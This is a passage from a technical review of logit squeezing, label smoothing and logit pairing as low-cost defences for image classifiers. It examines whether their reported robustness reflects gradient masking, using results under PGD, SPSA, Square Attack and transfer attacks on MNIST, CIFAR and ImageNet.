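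Suppose the gap is 1 and the norm of the gradient difference is 50. The estimate is then 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, so an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels should succeed. Halving every logit halves both the gap and the norm, so the estimate stays at 0.02. If training instead halves the gap but cuts the norm to 10, the estimate rises to 0.05, or nearly 13 levels, and the same attacker should fail.

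### Imitating adversarial training

Adversarial training makes this trade. Shafahi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, it shrinks the gradients far more than the gaps. They attribute the smaller gaps to the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Because the network keeps misclassifying perturbed images during adversarial training, it learns to be less confident.

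Shafahi and his co-authors' central inference is that a penalty on the logits would also shrink the gradients. At first this is only a guess from a correlation, because the attacked images could be what shrinks the gradients, with the smaller logits as a by-product.

They also found that the methods have a similar effect on the network's hidden neurons. The last hidden layer of their MNIST classifier has 1,024 neurons, all of which are active for at least some images after ordinary training. Adversarial training leaves about 400 of them effectively inactive, and so do squeezing and smoothing when combined with Gaussian noise. This may mean that the network has learned not to use features an attacker could exploit, but the count alone doesn't show that the three methods discard the same features.

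An experiment by Mądry and colleagues is a reason not to rely on such resemblances. They found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network had turned into a few thresholding filters, which output zero for any pixel below some brightness. A filter like this ignores small changes to dark pixels, so it looks like a sensible defence. They then built this and other features of the network into new models by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled those models on every test image.

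### What Gaussian noise adds

The penalties did not work on their own either. The table shows MNIST results from Shafahi and colleagues under a 40-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, with a random start and a budget of 0.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the squeezing coefficient is 2 and the smoothing strength is 0.75.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
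|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Logit squeezing alone | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Label smoothing alone | 99.37% | 0.00% |
| Label smoothing with noise | 99.23% | 78.35% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

If the effects of squeezing and noise simply added up, the combination would score about 11%. It scored 79.13%, so each depends on the other. The network trained with squeezing alone is a poor control because it misclassified more than a third of the clean images and had evidently not trained properly. Label smoothing without noise is a better control because its clean accuracy was normal, and the attack still succeeded on every image.

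A short calculation suggests why the combination works. Let $\eta$ be noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, independent for each pixel. Where a logit is roughly linear, $z_k(x+\eta) \approx z_k(x) + \nabla_x z_k \cdot \eta$. Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_k(x+\eta)^2\big] \approx z_k(x)^2 + \sigma^2 \,\|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2.$$

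A penalty on the squared logits of noisy images is thus also a penalty on the gradients. For a logit of 2 whose gradient has an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ raises the average penalty from 4 to 8, and half of that comes from the gradient. Without noise, the penalty is 4 regardless of the gradient. Kannan and colleagues added noise to the images before applying the penalty, as the calculation assumes. The calculation also fits the finding that logit squeezing with noise shrinks the gradients without aligning them, because the extra term depends on the size of each gradient but does not compare gradients with one another.

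The approximation is crude for noise as strong as 0.5, which changes many pixels by half their range. At that strength, the penalty is better understood as acting on the logits over a wide region around each image, which is how Shafahi and his co-authors explain the role of noise. The argument is weak here because random noise samples typical directions, while an attacker looks for the worst one. A small gradient limits the damage in every direction if the function is nearly linear. Otherwise, the network can behave well at almost all noisy images and still have adversarial examples that the noise never came near.

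Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of noise. With a smoothing strength of 0.2, accuracy under the same MNIST attack was 15.59% for noise of 0.1, 70.97% for 0.3, 76.81% for 0.5 and 66.34% for 0.7. The best of these values, 0.5, is above the attack's budget of 0.3. Shafahi and colleagues found that less noise tends to give higher linear estimates and better accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, while more noise helps against attacks with many steps. On CIFAR-10, with a smoothing strength of 0.95, raising the noise from 20 to 30 levels out of 255 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.00% to 53.93% but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 75.25% to 64.77%. Their own results therefore suggest that the linear estimate is a doubtful guide to the best training settings.

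### Accuracy under short attacks

The results that attracted the most attention compare a network trained with less compute to an adversarially trained one under the same white-box PGD attack. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Dataset and attack | Cheap defence | Its accuracy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 steps, budget 0.3 | Logit squeezing with noise | 86.4% (99.0%) | 93.2% (98.8%) |
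| SVHN, 10 steps, budget 12/255 | Clean logit pairing | 39.1% (95.5%) | 44.4% (96.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps, budget 8/255 | Logit squeezing with noise | 52.55% (92.68%) | 45.84% (87.25%) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps, budget 0.03 | Label smoothing alone | 41.7% (86.9%) | 46.1% (75.8%) |

The first two rows come from Kannan and colleagues, whose attack moved each pixel by up to 0.01 per step on MNIST and 3/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing score 5 to 7 points below adversarial training, which they describe as competitive because the two methods need less computation. They also noted that they had no proof the true robustness was close to these figures, and that someone might develop better attacks.

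The third row, from Shafahi and colleagues, is the most striking result in favour of logit regularization. Defences normally trade clean accuracy for robustness, but the squeezed network led by 6.7 points under attack and 5.4 points on clean images. Under FGSM its lead was 20 points (76.37% against 56.22%).

But the lead under PGD depends on what the attack maximizes. The same paper repeated the test with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy. The squeezed network then scored 48.78% and the adversarially trained one 46.90%. If we take the lower of the two scores for each network, the lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.9. Label smoothing was affected more. One smoothed network scored 53.93% under the cross-entropy attack, the highest figure in the comparison, but 40.68% under the other, which is below adversarial training. A 13-point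 gap between two attacks of equal length suggests that at least one of them misses many adversarial examples.

The headline network was the best of four squeezed CIFAR-10 networks in the paper, which differ in the amount of noise and the length of training. Three of them beat adversarial training's 45.84% under the cross-entropy attack, and two still do when we count each network's lower accuracy across the two attack losses.

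On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing had 30.91% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 17.08% for an adversarially trained network. The squeezed network again had higher clean accuracy. The margin under attack was larger than on CIFAR-10, but the adversarial training used only a two-step attack, so the baseline was weak.

Label smoothing alone requires the least computation of the defences in the table, and its result is in some ways the most surprising. Summers and Dinneen changed only the training targets. In their experiments, ten steps of PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0% but a smoothed network's only to 41.7%, and smoothing lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. They got this result without Gaussian noise, which is hard to reconcile with the complete failure of smoothing without noise on MNIST, although the MNIST perturbation budget is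 ten times as large.

But their result did not carry over to other datasets. Under the same ten-step test, smoothed networks were only 4.4% accurate on SVHN and 0.9% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues had measured 1.6% accuracy for label smoothing under PGD. The number of classes could explain some of this, since a given smoothing strength constrains the logits less when there are more classes, but SVHN has ten classes, like CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 34.4% as the attack grew from five steps to twenty, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 51.0% to 45.3%.

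Other groups reproduced part of these results. Kannan and his co-authors had not released their squeezed or clean-paired models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. Under the same default 40-step attack on MNIST, their squeezed network scored 70.6%, well below the original 86.4%. The best squeezed network from Shafahi and colleagues also fell short, at 79.13%. On CIFAR-10, Mosbach et al. used a budget of 16 and ten steps, and squeezing again beat full adversarial training, 27.0% to 16.0%, while clean logit pairing scored only 2.8%. Under their strongest attack, however, squeezing fell behind adversarial training.

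Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking, which they knew could produce such figures. When they raised the budget to the full range of pixel values, PGD reduced a squeezed CIFAR-10 network to 0.00% accuracy, as it should. Plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth. They also tried more restarts and more steps, and conceded that adversarial training did better under the longest attack. They still saw a case for squeezing because of its clean accuracy, speed and results against transferred images.

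### The saving in computation

Adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues point out that the computation added by clean logit pairing grows only with the number of logits, not with the number of attack steps, the depth of the network or the size of the images.

When Kannan and his co-authors adversarially trained a model on ImageNet in 2018, they used 53 graphics processors for about six days, or more than 300 processor-days. Few university groups could have afforded this, and fewer still could have repeated it to tune the settings. Kannan and his co-authors argued that people are more likely to adopt a defence if it costs little, which matters if the aim is to protect systems in use.

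Shafahi and colleagues compared their squeezed networks on CIFAR-10 with a network adversarially trained for 80,000 updates with a 7-step attack, which they count as equal to 640,000 ordinary updates. Their best squeezed network took 160,000 ordinary updates, a quarter of the computation. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where squeezing took 28.8 hours and adversarial training took 34.3, because the adversarial training there used only a 2-step attack.

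Longer training uses some of the compute that logit regularization saves. With a smoothing strength of 0.95 and noise of 0.3, accuracy under the 40-step MNIST attack was 60.70% after 100,000 updates, 74.02% after 400,000 and 83.60% after two million, which was still almost ten points below adversarial training. Two million ordinary updates take about as many passes as 49,000 updates with a 40-step attack.

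Finding good settings also takes compute. On MNIST, raising the squeezing coefficient from 5 to 10 made training collapse, leaving the network with a clean accuracy of 12.93%, hardly better than guessing. Shafahi and his co-authors report that such failures were common with strong squeezing and rare with label smoothing. A single run takes little compute, but a fair total would include the failed runs.

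### How far to trust the linear estimate

The accuracies were measured without using the linear estimate, but the explanation for them relies on it. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate gave an accuracy of 54.97%, close to the 56.22% that Shafahi and colleagues measured under FGSM.

The agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because FGSM takes its single step from the gradient at the clean image and so relies on the same assumption that the test was meant to check. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same network's accuracy was 45.84%, so the estimate was at least nine points too high.

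On MNIST the formula erred in the other direction, and by much more. It predicted 56.73%, while the adversarially trained network scored 95.25% under FGSM and 93.20% under 40-step PGD. Weak attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because the derivation specifies which perturbation should succeed, a full step against the sign of the gradient difference. FGSM on the logits takes almost exactly this step, and the network still classified 95.41% of the images correctly. The specified perturbation therefore fails on most of the images that the formula predicted would be misclassified.

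There are at least two likely reasons. First, a budget of 0.3 is nearly a third of the pixel range, and most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. A black pixel cannot get darker and a white pixel cannot get lighter, but the formula assumes that every pixel can move either way. Second, Mądry and colleagues found that their network thresholds its input. For example, a filter might output the amount by which a pixel exceeds 0.8, and zero below that. For a white pixel, the output is 0.2 and the slope is 1, so the linear estimate predicts that reducing the brightness by 0.3 will lower the output by 0.3. The output can only fall by 0.2, because it reaches zero when the brightness drops to 0.8.

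In that example the true function is flatter than its gradient at the clean image suggests, so the estimate is too low. An overestimate is more worrying for logit regularization. Suppose the gap is 1 and the norm of the gradient difference is 2 at the clean image, which gives an estimate of 0.5, half the pixel range. If the norm jumps to 100 once the perturbation reaches 0.01, the gap is still 0.98 there but can vanish before the perturbation reaches 0.02. The estimate is then about 25 times too large. A penalty that flattens the function around the training images but leaves it steep a little farther out would produce this kind of overestimate.

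Goodfellow (2018) described a failure of this kind in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a month after he and his co-authors proposed logit pairing. The CLEVER score is meant to estimate a lower bound on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. Goodfellow showed that gradient masking can push the score above the size of perturbations that fool the network, and noted that an estimated lower bound is not guaranteed to hold.

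A guarantee has to cover the whole neighbourhood of the image. If the norm of the gradient difference never exceeds $M$ within the budget, no perturbation smaller than $m/M$ can close the gap. In the example above, $M$ is 100 and the guaranteed distance is 0.01, which is pessimistic but safe. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derived similar lower bounds for individual images. Shafahi and colleagues measured the gradients of squeezed and smoothed networks at clean test images, which gives no such bound, so the evidence that those networks are robust has to come from attacks.

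## The case that it only makes adversarial examples harder to find

Later in 2018, Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing and attacked them for much longer than Kannan and colleagues had. Almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared. They attributed this to gradient masking, arguing that the penalties leave adversarial examples within the budget but change the loss around each image, so an attack following the gradient usually stops before reaching one. If they are right, the accuracies measured under 10 to 40 steps of PGD mostly reflect how hard it is to find adversarial examples.

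### How gradient masking stops an attack

PGD follows the gradient one step at a time, so it reaches an adversarial example only if the loss keeps rising along the way.

Suppose an attacker can shift an image along a single line, anywhere from -8 to +8 units. The loss rises from -8 to a peak of 1.2 at +3, dips at +5, and climbs to 2.6 at +8. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, or 2.30, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one other class must have a higher one. The image at +8 is therefore an adversarial example.

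PGD with a step of 2 goes from 0 to 2 and then to 4, where the loss slopes back towards the small peak, so it keeps switching between 2 and 4 for as long as it runs. With a step of 6, it reaches 6, which is past the dip, and then 8. A random start also works if it lands to the right of the dip, which happens 3 times in 16. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the share of starting points that work may be far smaller.

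Flat regions cause a different problem. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient does not hinder it if the signs are right. But where the loss hardly changes, the signs depend on slight local irregularities and do not reliably indicate where the loss is high farther away.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied a kind of gradient masking that they call obfuscated gradients. They found that seven of the nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box security without a proof relied on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: operations that make the gradient wrong or non-existent, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of computation in which the gradient explodes or vanishes.

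Logit regularization involves none of these, so the attacker can compute the network's gradient correctly at every point. Mosbach and colleagues still count it as masking, because an attack that follows the correct gradient often gets stuck at a low local maximum of the loss.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also described how defences with obfuscated gradients tend to behave under attack. One-step attacks may outperform multi-step attacks, and gradient-free attacks may outperform gradient-based ones. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Allowing larger perturbations may not lower accuracy, and even unlimited perturbations may leave some images correctly classified. Any of these results suggests that the gradient-based attack is missing adversarial examples.

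*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high accuracy under white-box attacks combined with low accuracy under black-box attacks as a strong indication of masking. If accuracy under black-box attacks is only fair, the paper suggests a mixture of masking and real robustness.

A network may pass all of these checks and still have adversarial examples that the attack failed to find. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that it had become a trend to declare a defence sound if it passed. They argue that this is a mistake, because the five signs do not cover every case of obfuscation. They were writing about defences that inject random noise into the network, but the same reasoning applies to other defences.

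### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing, the borderline method that uses attacked copies during training, came under scrutiny before the penalties that need less compute. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy for it on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack had a budget of 16 levels and pushed each image towards a random wrong class.

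Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network from the official code release. In the release's own evaluation program, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

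They also followed the attack step by step on individual images. The loss rose more slowly on the paired network than on an ordinary one, but the attack succeeded on both, and at a budget of 16 levels the accuracy of both networks was about zero. Plots of the loss sometimes showed a bumpier surface, with a depression close to the image. The training slowed the attack but did not make the network more robust at that budget.

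Engstrom and colleagues identified possible reasons in the training objective. The version they analysed applied the cross-entropy to clean images, while adversarial training applies it to attacked ones. The training attack also targeted a chosen wrong class, whereas the theory calls for the perturbation that increases the loss most.

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore describe different networks, and the second does not refute the first. The 0.6% figure does show that a network trained by the published method and offered as an example of it had almost no robustness.

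Others objected that the conclusion was too broad. Mosbach and colleagues pointed out that the test covered one ImageNet network trained on clean examples, while the original proposal mainly recommended using logit pairing with training batches that were half clean and half attacked. Summers and Dinneen noted that nobody had refuted the improvements on smaller datasets.

The objection had some merit. Mosbach and colleagues tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, but with only clean images in the cross-entropy. Under their strongest attack it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST, slightly more than the 88.0% for full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7%, compared with 6.7% for full adversarial training. But on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a second network, released by Kannan and colleagues, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether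 the small gains that remain are real robustness or a further effect of a distorted loss surface.

### A grid of settings and 10,000 restarts

The penalties on clean images did much worse. On MNIST, the default PGD attack takes 40 steps of 2.55 levels, within a budget of 76.5. Mosbach and colleagues first measured accuracy over a grid of step sizes and numbers of steps, and found that the attack worked better with more and larger steps. Their stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 levels, each almost two-thirds of the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16, they went from 10 steps of 2 levels to 400 steps of 4.

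They then added random restarts, 10,000 per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and training | Default PGD, one start | Stronger PGD, one start | Stronger PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
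| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On MNIST, better attack settings removed nearly half of the squeezed network's accuracy, and the restarts removed most of the rest. The same attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 7.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the default attack was too weak for every network, and the adversarially trained network also lost more than half of its accuracy. But squeezing went from 11 points ahead of adversarial training to 5 points behind it.

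Results on Tiny ImageNet were similar. Accuracy under the default attack was 12.8% with logit squeezing, 12.2% with clean logit pairing and 3.9% for an ordinary network. An attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts reduced these to 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.4%.

To see why so many restarts were necessary, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images for the network trained with clean logit pairing. For some images, the loss rose above the level that guarantees an error only when the run began from a good starting point. If one start in a thousand works, ten restarts succeed about 1% of the time, while 10,000 restarts almost always succeed. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that the final losses on their adversarially trained networks clustered tightly whatever the starting point.

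A perturbation within the budget that fools the network counts as a failure however many settings the attacker tried first, so it is fair to tune an attack on the same images used to score the defence. For the squeezed MNIST network, 5.0% is therefore a better estimate of robust accuracy than 70.6%.

The result applies directly only to the networks tested. Mosbach and colleagues used one squeezing strength per dataset and, on CIFAR-10, a fairly small 20-layer network with a clean accuracy of 81.7%. Stronger penalties, larger networks or longer training could do better, and Shafahi and colleagues later tried all three.

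### Attacks that do not use the gradient

If the gradient is the problem, an attack that doesn't compute it should do better. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which only needs to evaluate the loss. After a single run on MNIST, accuracy was 54.1% for the network trained with logit squeezing and 44.8% for the one trained with clean logit pairing. Judged by these figures alone, both networks would seem considerably robust.

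SPSA did poorly because it estimates the gradient and then follows the estimate. At each step it draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, evaluates the loss a short distance $c$ away in both directions, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + c\,v) - L(x - c\,v)}{2c}\; v.$$

Averaged over many random vectors, $\hat g$ approximates the gradient. This estimate helps when the exact gradient is missing, wrong or very noisy, and it smooths out irregularities narrower than about $c$. A squeezed network's gradient has none of these problems but leads to the wrong peak, and an estimate of it tends to lead there too. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA from only one start per image. PGD from one start, with the same number of steps but larger ones, left 39.0% accuracy, so SPSA was the weaker attack.

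Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Square Attack* about finite-difference attacks in general. Their attack picks a random square region of the image, pushes its pixels to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. The attack accepts only improvements, so it can still get stuck, but its moves are large and do not depend on the local slope.

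They ran it on the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had made public, with up to 20,000 queries per image and no restarts.

| Network | SPSA, one run | Square Attack, one run | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 54.1% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 13.6% | 7.2% | 1.7% |

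The squeezed MNIST network clearly shows a classic sign of masking: an attack with less access to the network did more damage. Default PGD, with full access, left 70.6% accuracy, while an attack that could only read the network's scores left 2.6%. The test is a useful confirmation because the method of attack is so different, although the two groups share two members, Andriushchenko and Hein.

A gradient-based attack may need 10,000 restarts of 200 steps, or two million gradient computations, to fool the network on a difficult image. Square Attack reached about the same accuracy with at most 20,000 evaluations and no gradients. This also weakens a possible argument for logit regularization, that a network is worth having if fooling it takes a lot of computation.

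Kanai and colleagues used the same attack to argue the opposite. They trained their own CIFAR-10 networks in two architectures and attacked them with 5,000 queries at a budget of 8 levels. Networks trained with squeezing kept 20.1% and 30.2% accuracy in the two architectures, and those trained with label smoothing kept 27.6% and 38.4%, while ordinary networks kept 0.3% and 0.2%. The attack is a random search that does not depend on gradients, so they concluded that limiting the logits does more than obfuscate gradients.

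This is the best evidence that the penalties have some real effect. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, since a network may resist some attacks at 8 levels and almost none at 16. But the figures are probably well above the true robust accuracy. Even on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack with 5,000 queries left accuracy about 9 points higher than the best gradient-based attack. Kanai and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each attack, so the network that did best against Square Attack may not be the one that did best against PGD. Adversarial training without any logit penalty kept accuracy at 54.5% and 59.7% in the same test, more than 20 points above the best result for a penalty alone.

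### Label smoothing under 1,000 steps

Summers and Dinneen checked their surprising result with longer attacks. They too used CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8 levels.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing alone | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |

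Using fifty times as many attack steps reduced the accuracy of adversarial training by a tenth of a point, while label smoothing lost four-fifths of its remaining accuracy. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing provides a mild amount of real robustness but can make adversarial examples much harder to find. They did not know how it does this.

SPSA worked well here, unlike in the MNIST tests, and PGD did not need thousands of restarts. This is probably because the loss around these images rises slowly or along a winding path, so an attack eventually succeeds if it takes enough steps. On the squeezed MNIST networks, extra steps from a bad start would often not have helped. Gradient masking can evidently take more than one form even within logit regularization, and a test that exposes it in one network may miss it in another.

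A smoothing strength of 0.01, which still sets the target probability of the correct class at 0.99, raised accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as the smoothing increased. Such a small change in the target is more likely to have changed the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM relies on entirely, than to have made a third of the test images robust.

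The last row of the table suggests a smaller problem with methods that do train on attacked images. Adversarial logit pairing lost almost no accuracy when PGD went from 20 steps to 1,000, but it lost 2.4 points under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen inferred that pairing probably causes some masking that even 1,000 steps of PGD do not reveal. They ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, so the sample may account for part of the difference.

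### The checks by Shafahi and colleagues

Shafahi and colleagues published a year after Mosbach and colleagues but don't cite them. They checked for gradient masking at an attack budget of 8 on one sample network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier trained with strong squeezing and noise of 30 levels.

They repeated a 20-step attack on the cross-entropy from up to nine random starts. Accuracy went from 52.3% with one start to 50.21% with five and 49.86% with nine. In another test they lengthened the attack, this time using Carlini and Wagner's loss, and found the following:

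| Number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

They describe these changes as slight, but the loss of 8.8 points is more than a sixth of the starting figure. It is still far smaller than the smoothed network's collapse in the previous table, and the curve flattens after 100 steps. The network nevertheless ends up less accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.28% accuracy under the best single gradient-based attack in Croce and Hein's tests.

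The restart test is much weaker than it looks. Nine starts would almost certainly miss an adversarial example that only one start in a thousand can reach, and each run had only 20 steps, which the second test shows to be too few. Shafahi and colleagues did not combine long runs with restarts, and neither test varied the step size. In the experiments by Mosbach and colleagues, the squeezed CIFAR-10 network still had 7.0% accuracy after one run of 400 steps, and 100 such runs reduced it to 1.7%. The same proportional drop would reduce 41.58% to about 10%. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion in a different network at half the budget, but the calculation shows how much a single-start figure may overstate robustness.

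Their CIFAR-100 results are somewhat more favourable to squeezing. As the attack went from 20 to 200 steps, the better squeezed network's accuracy fell from 30.91% to 26.00%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 17.08% to 16.50%. The squeezed network lost far more accuracy but still led by 9.5 points. However, the adversarially trained baseline was weak, and the attack again used no restarts.

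In a third check, Shafahi and colleagues raised the perturbation budget. Accuracy fell to 14.48% at 50 levels, 2.07% at 100 and 0.00% at 255, which they took as evidence that the network was not obfuscating gradients. Accuracy well above zero at 255 levels would have been strong evidence of obfuscation, but a fall to zero is only weak evidence against it. At 255 levels the attacker may replace the image with any other image, so adversarial examples are plentiful and even a poor search finds one. At 8 levels they may be rare and hard to reach. Popovic and colleagues warn against the kind of inference that Shafahi and colleagues made.

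### What a plot of the loss can show

Shafahi and colleagues plotted loss surfaces that looked smooth, while Mosbach and colleagues had found local peaks around some images for their own CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing. The networks differ, so both observations may be correct.

Such plots are weak evidence in any case. Each one varies a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, along just two directions. Both groups chose the directions at random, and random directions have little effect on the loss. Shafahi and colleagues show this in an appendix, where they replace one random direction with the sign of the gradient. The loss then changes a great deal along the gradient direction and hardly at all along the random one. They take the strong change as a sign that the gradient is not masked. The change shows that the gradient is informative at the clean image, but an attack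 also needs informative gradients at the points it moves to afterwards.

A bumpy loss plot can also wrongly suggest masking. The MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with adversarial logit pairing had a local peak in the loss at the clean image, but it still kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts.

### An odd row in the appendix

One row in the full CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues at first appears to prove masking. A network trained with a smoothing strength of 0.9, noise of 30 levels and 80,000 updates had 90.59% clean accuracy and 33.89% under 20 steps of PGD, but only 2.04% under FGSM. A one-step attack beating a 20-step attack by 32 points is among the clearest warning signs of masking. If the figures are right, the network's robust accuracy is at most 2.04%.

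The odd network's scores may well be wrong. Similar networks in the same table, with smoothing strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, score above 70% under FGSM. The odd network also scores about 10% on every set of images transferred from another model, which is chance level for ten classes, while the similar networks score about 68%. A mix-up of saved networks or a faulty test run would explain this better than masking does, so the row is poor evidence for either side.

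Stronger evidence comes from a network with a smoothing strength of 0.95 and noise of 40 levels. It kept 46.82% accuracy when the 20-step attack used the cross-entropy loss and 19.27% when it used Carlini and Wagner's loss, so the first attack missed adversarial examples for at least 27% of the test images. The sample network with strong squeezing shows no such gap, and the lowest accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues report for it at a budget of 8 is 40.94%. Its robust accuracy could be close to that figure or far below it, because they never attacked it with the combination of long runs and many restarts that had broken the earlier squeezed networks.

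## The case that it helps against attacks made on another model

An attacker who cannot compute a network's gradient may have to rely on a transfer attack. Logit regularization might help against this attacker even if it fails against one with full access. Summers and Dinneen took this view of label smoothing. A 1,000-step white-box attack reduced their smoothed CIFAR-10 network to 7.2% accuracy, but its lowest accuracy in transfer tests was higher than that of any other network they trained. Shafahi and colleagues also treat accuracy on transferred images as evidence for squeezing.

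A defence that adds almost no computation would be useful even if it worked only against transfer attacks, but the evidence that it does depends heavily on which network was used to make the perturbed images.

### How to build a transfer test

In a transfer test, the evaluator uses a source model and an attack algorithm to generate images, then runs every target model on them. *PubDef* (2023), which proposes a defence against transfer attacks, defines each attack as a pairing of a source model with an attack algorithm. Three sources and four algorithms therefore give twelve attacks, and a target may score differently on each.

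In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) show how much the algorithm matters. For their benchmark, they used one source model, the 50-layer ResNet-50, to perturb 1,000 ImageNet-style images by up to 16 levels, then tested the images on 12 other models. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 (ordinary target) | Adversarially trained target |
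|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 40.0% |
| Iterated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 39.7% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 40.6% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 87.8% | 42.9% |

Iterated FGSM is PGD without the random start. It fools the source model almost every time but transfers to VGG-16 less well than a single step, because it fits the perturbation too closely to the source model. RAP searches for a perturbation that keeps the loss high even after a further small change chosen to lower it. Such a perturbation lies in a broad region of high loss, which another network is more likely to share.

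Under iterated FGSM, VGG-16 looks slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network, with 63.5% accuracy compared with 60.3%. Under RAP, the figures are 12.2% and 57.1%. Much of the adversarially trained network's error rate may not come from the attack, since it includes images that the network would misclassify without an attack.

How the evaluator stores the images can also affect the results. Some studies test perturbations with fractional pixel values, but a real attacker usually has to submit an image file, and saving the file rounds those values. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them.

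### Five sources and five targets on CIFAR-10

Summers and Dinneen varied the source network, on which the adversarial images were made, but always used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03. They compared ordinary training, label smoothing, adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing, and their own combination of adversarial training with several kinds of logit regularization. They used each kind of network as a source and a separately trained copy of it as a target. The columns after clean accuracy give each target's accuracy on adversarial images made on the named source.

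| Target | Clean | Ordinary | Smoothed | Adversarially trained | Logit pairing | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 67.3% |
| Smoothed | 86.9% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 67.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 75.8% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 55.7% |
| Logit pairing | 74.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 56.4% |
| Combination | 68.5% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.5% | 59.4% | 54.3% |

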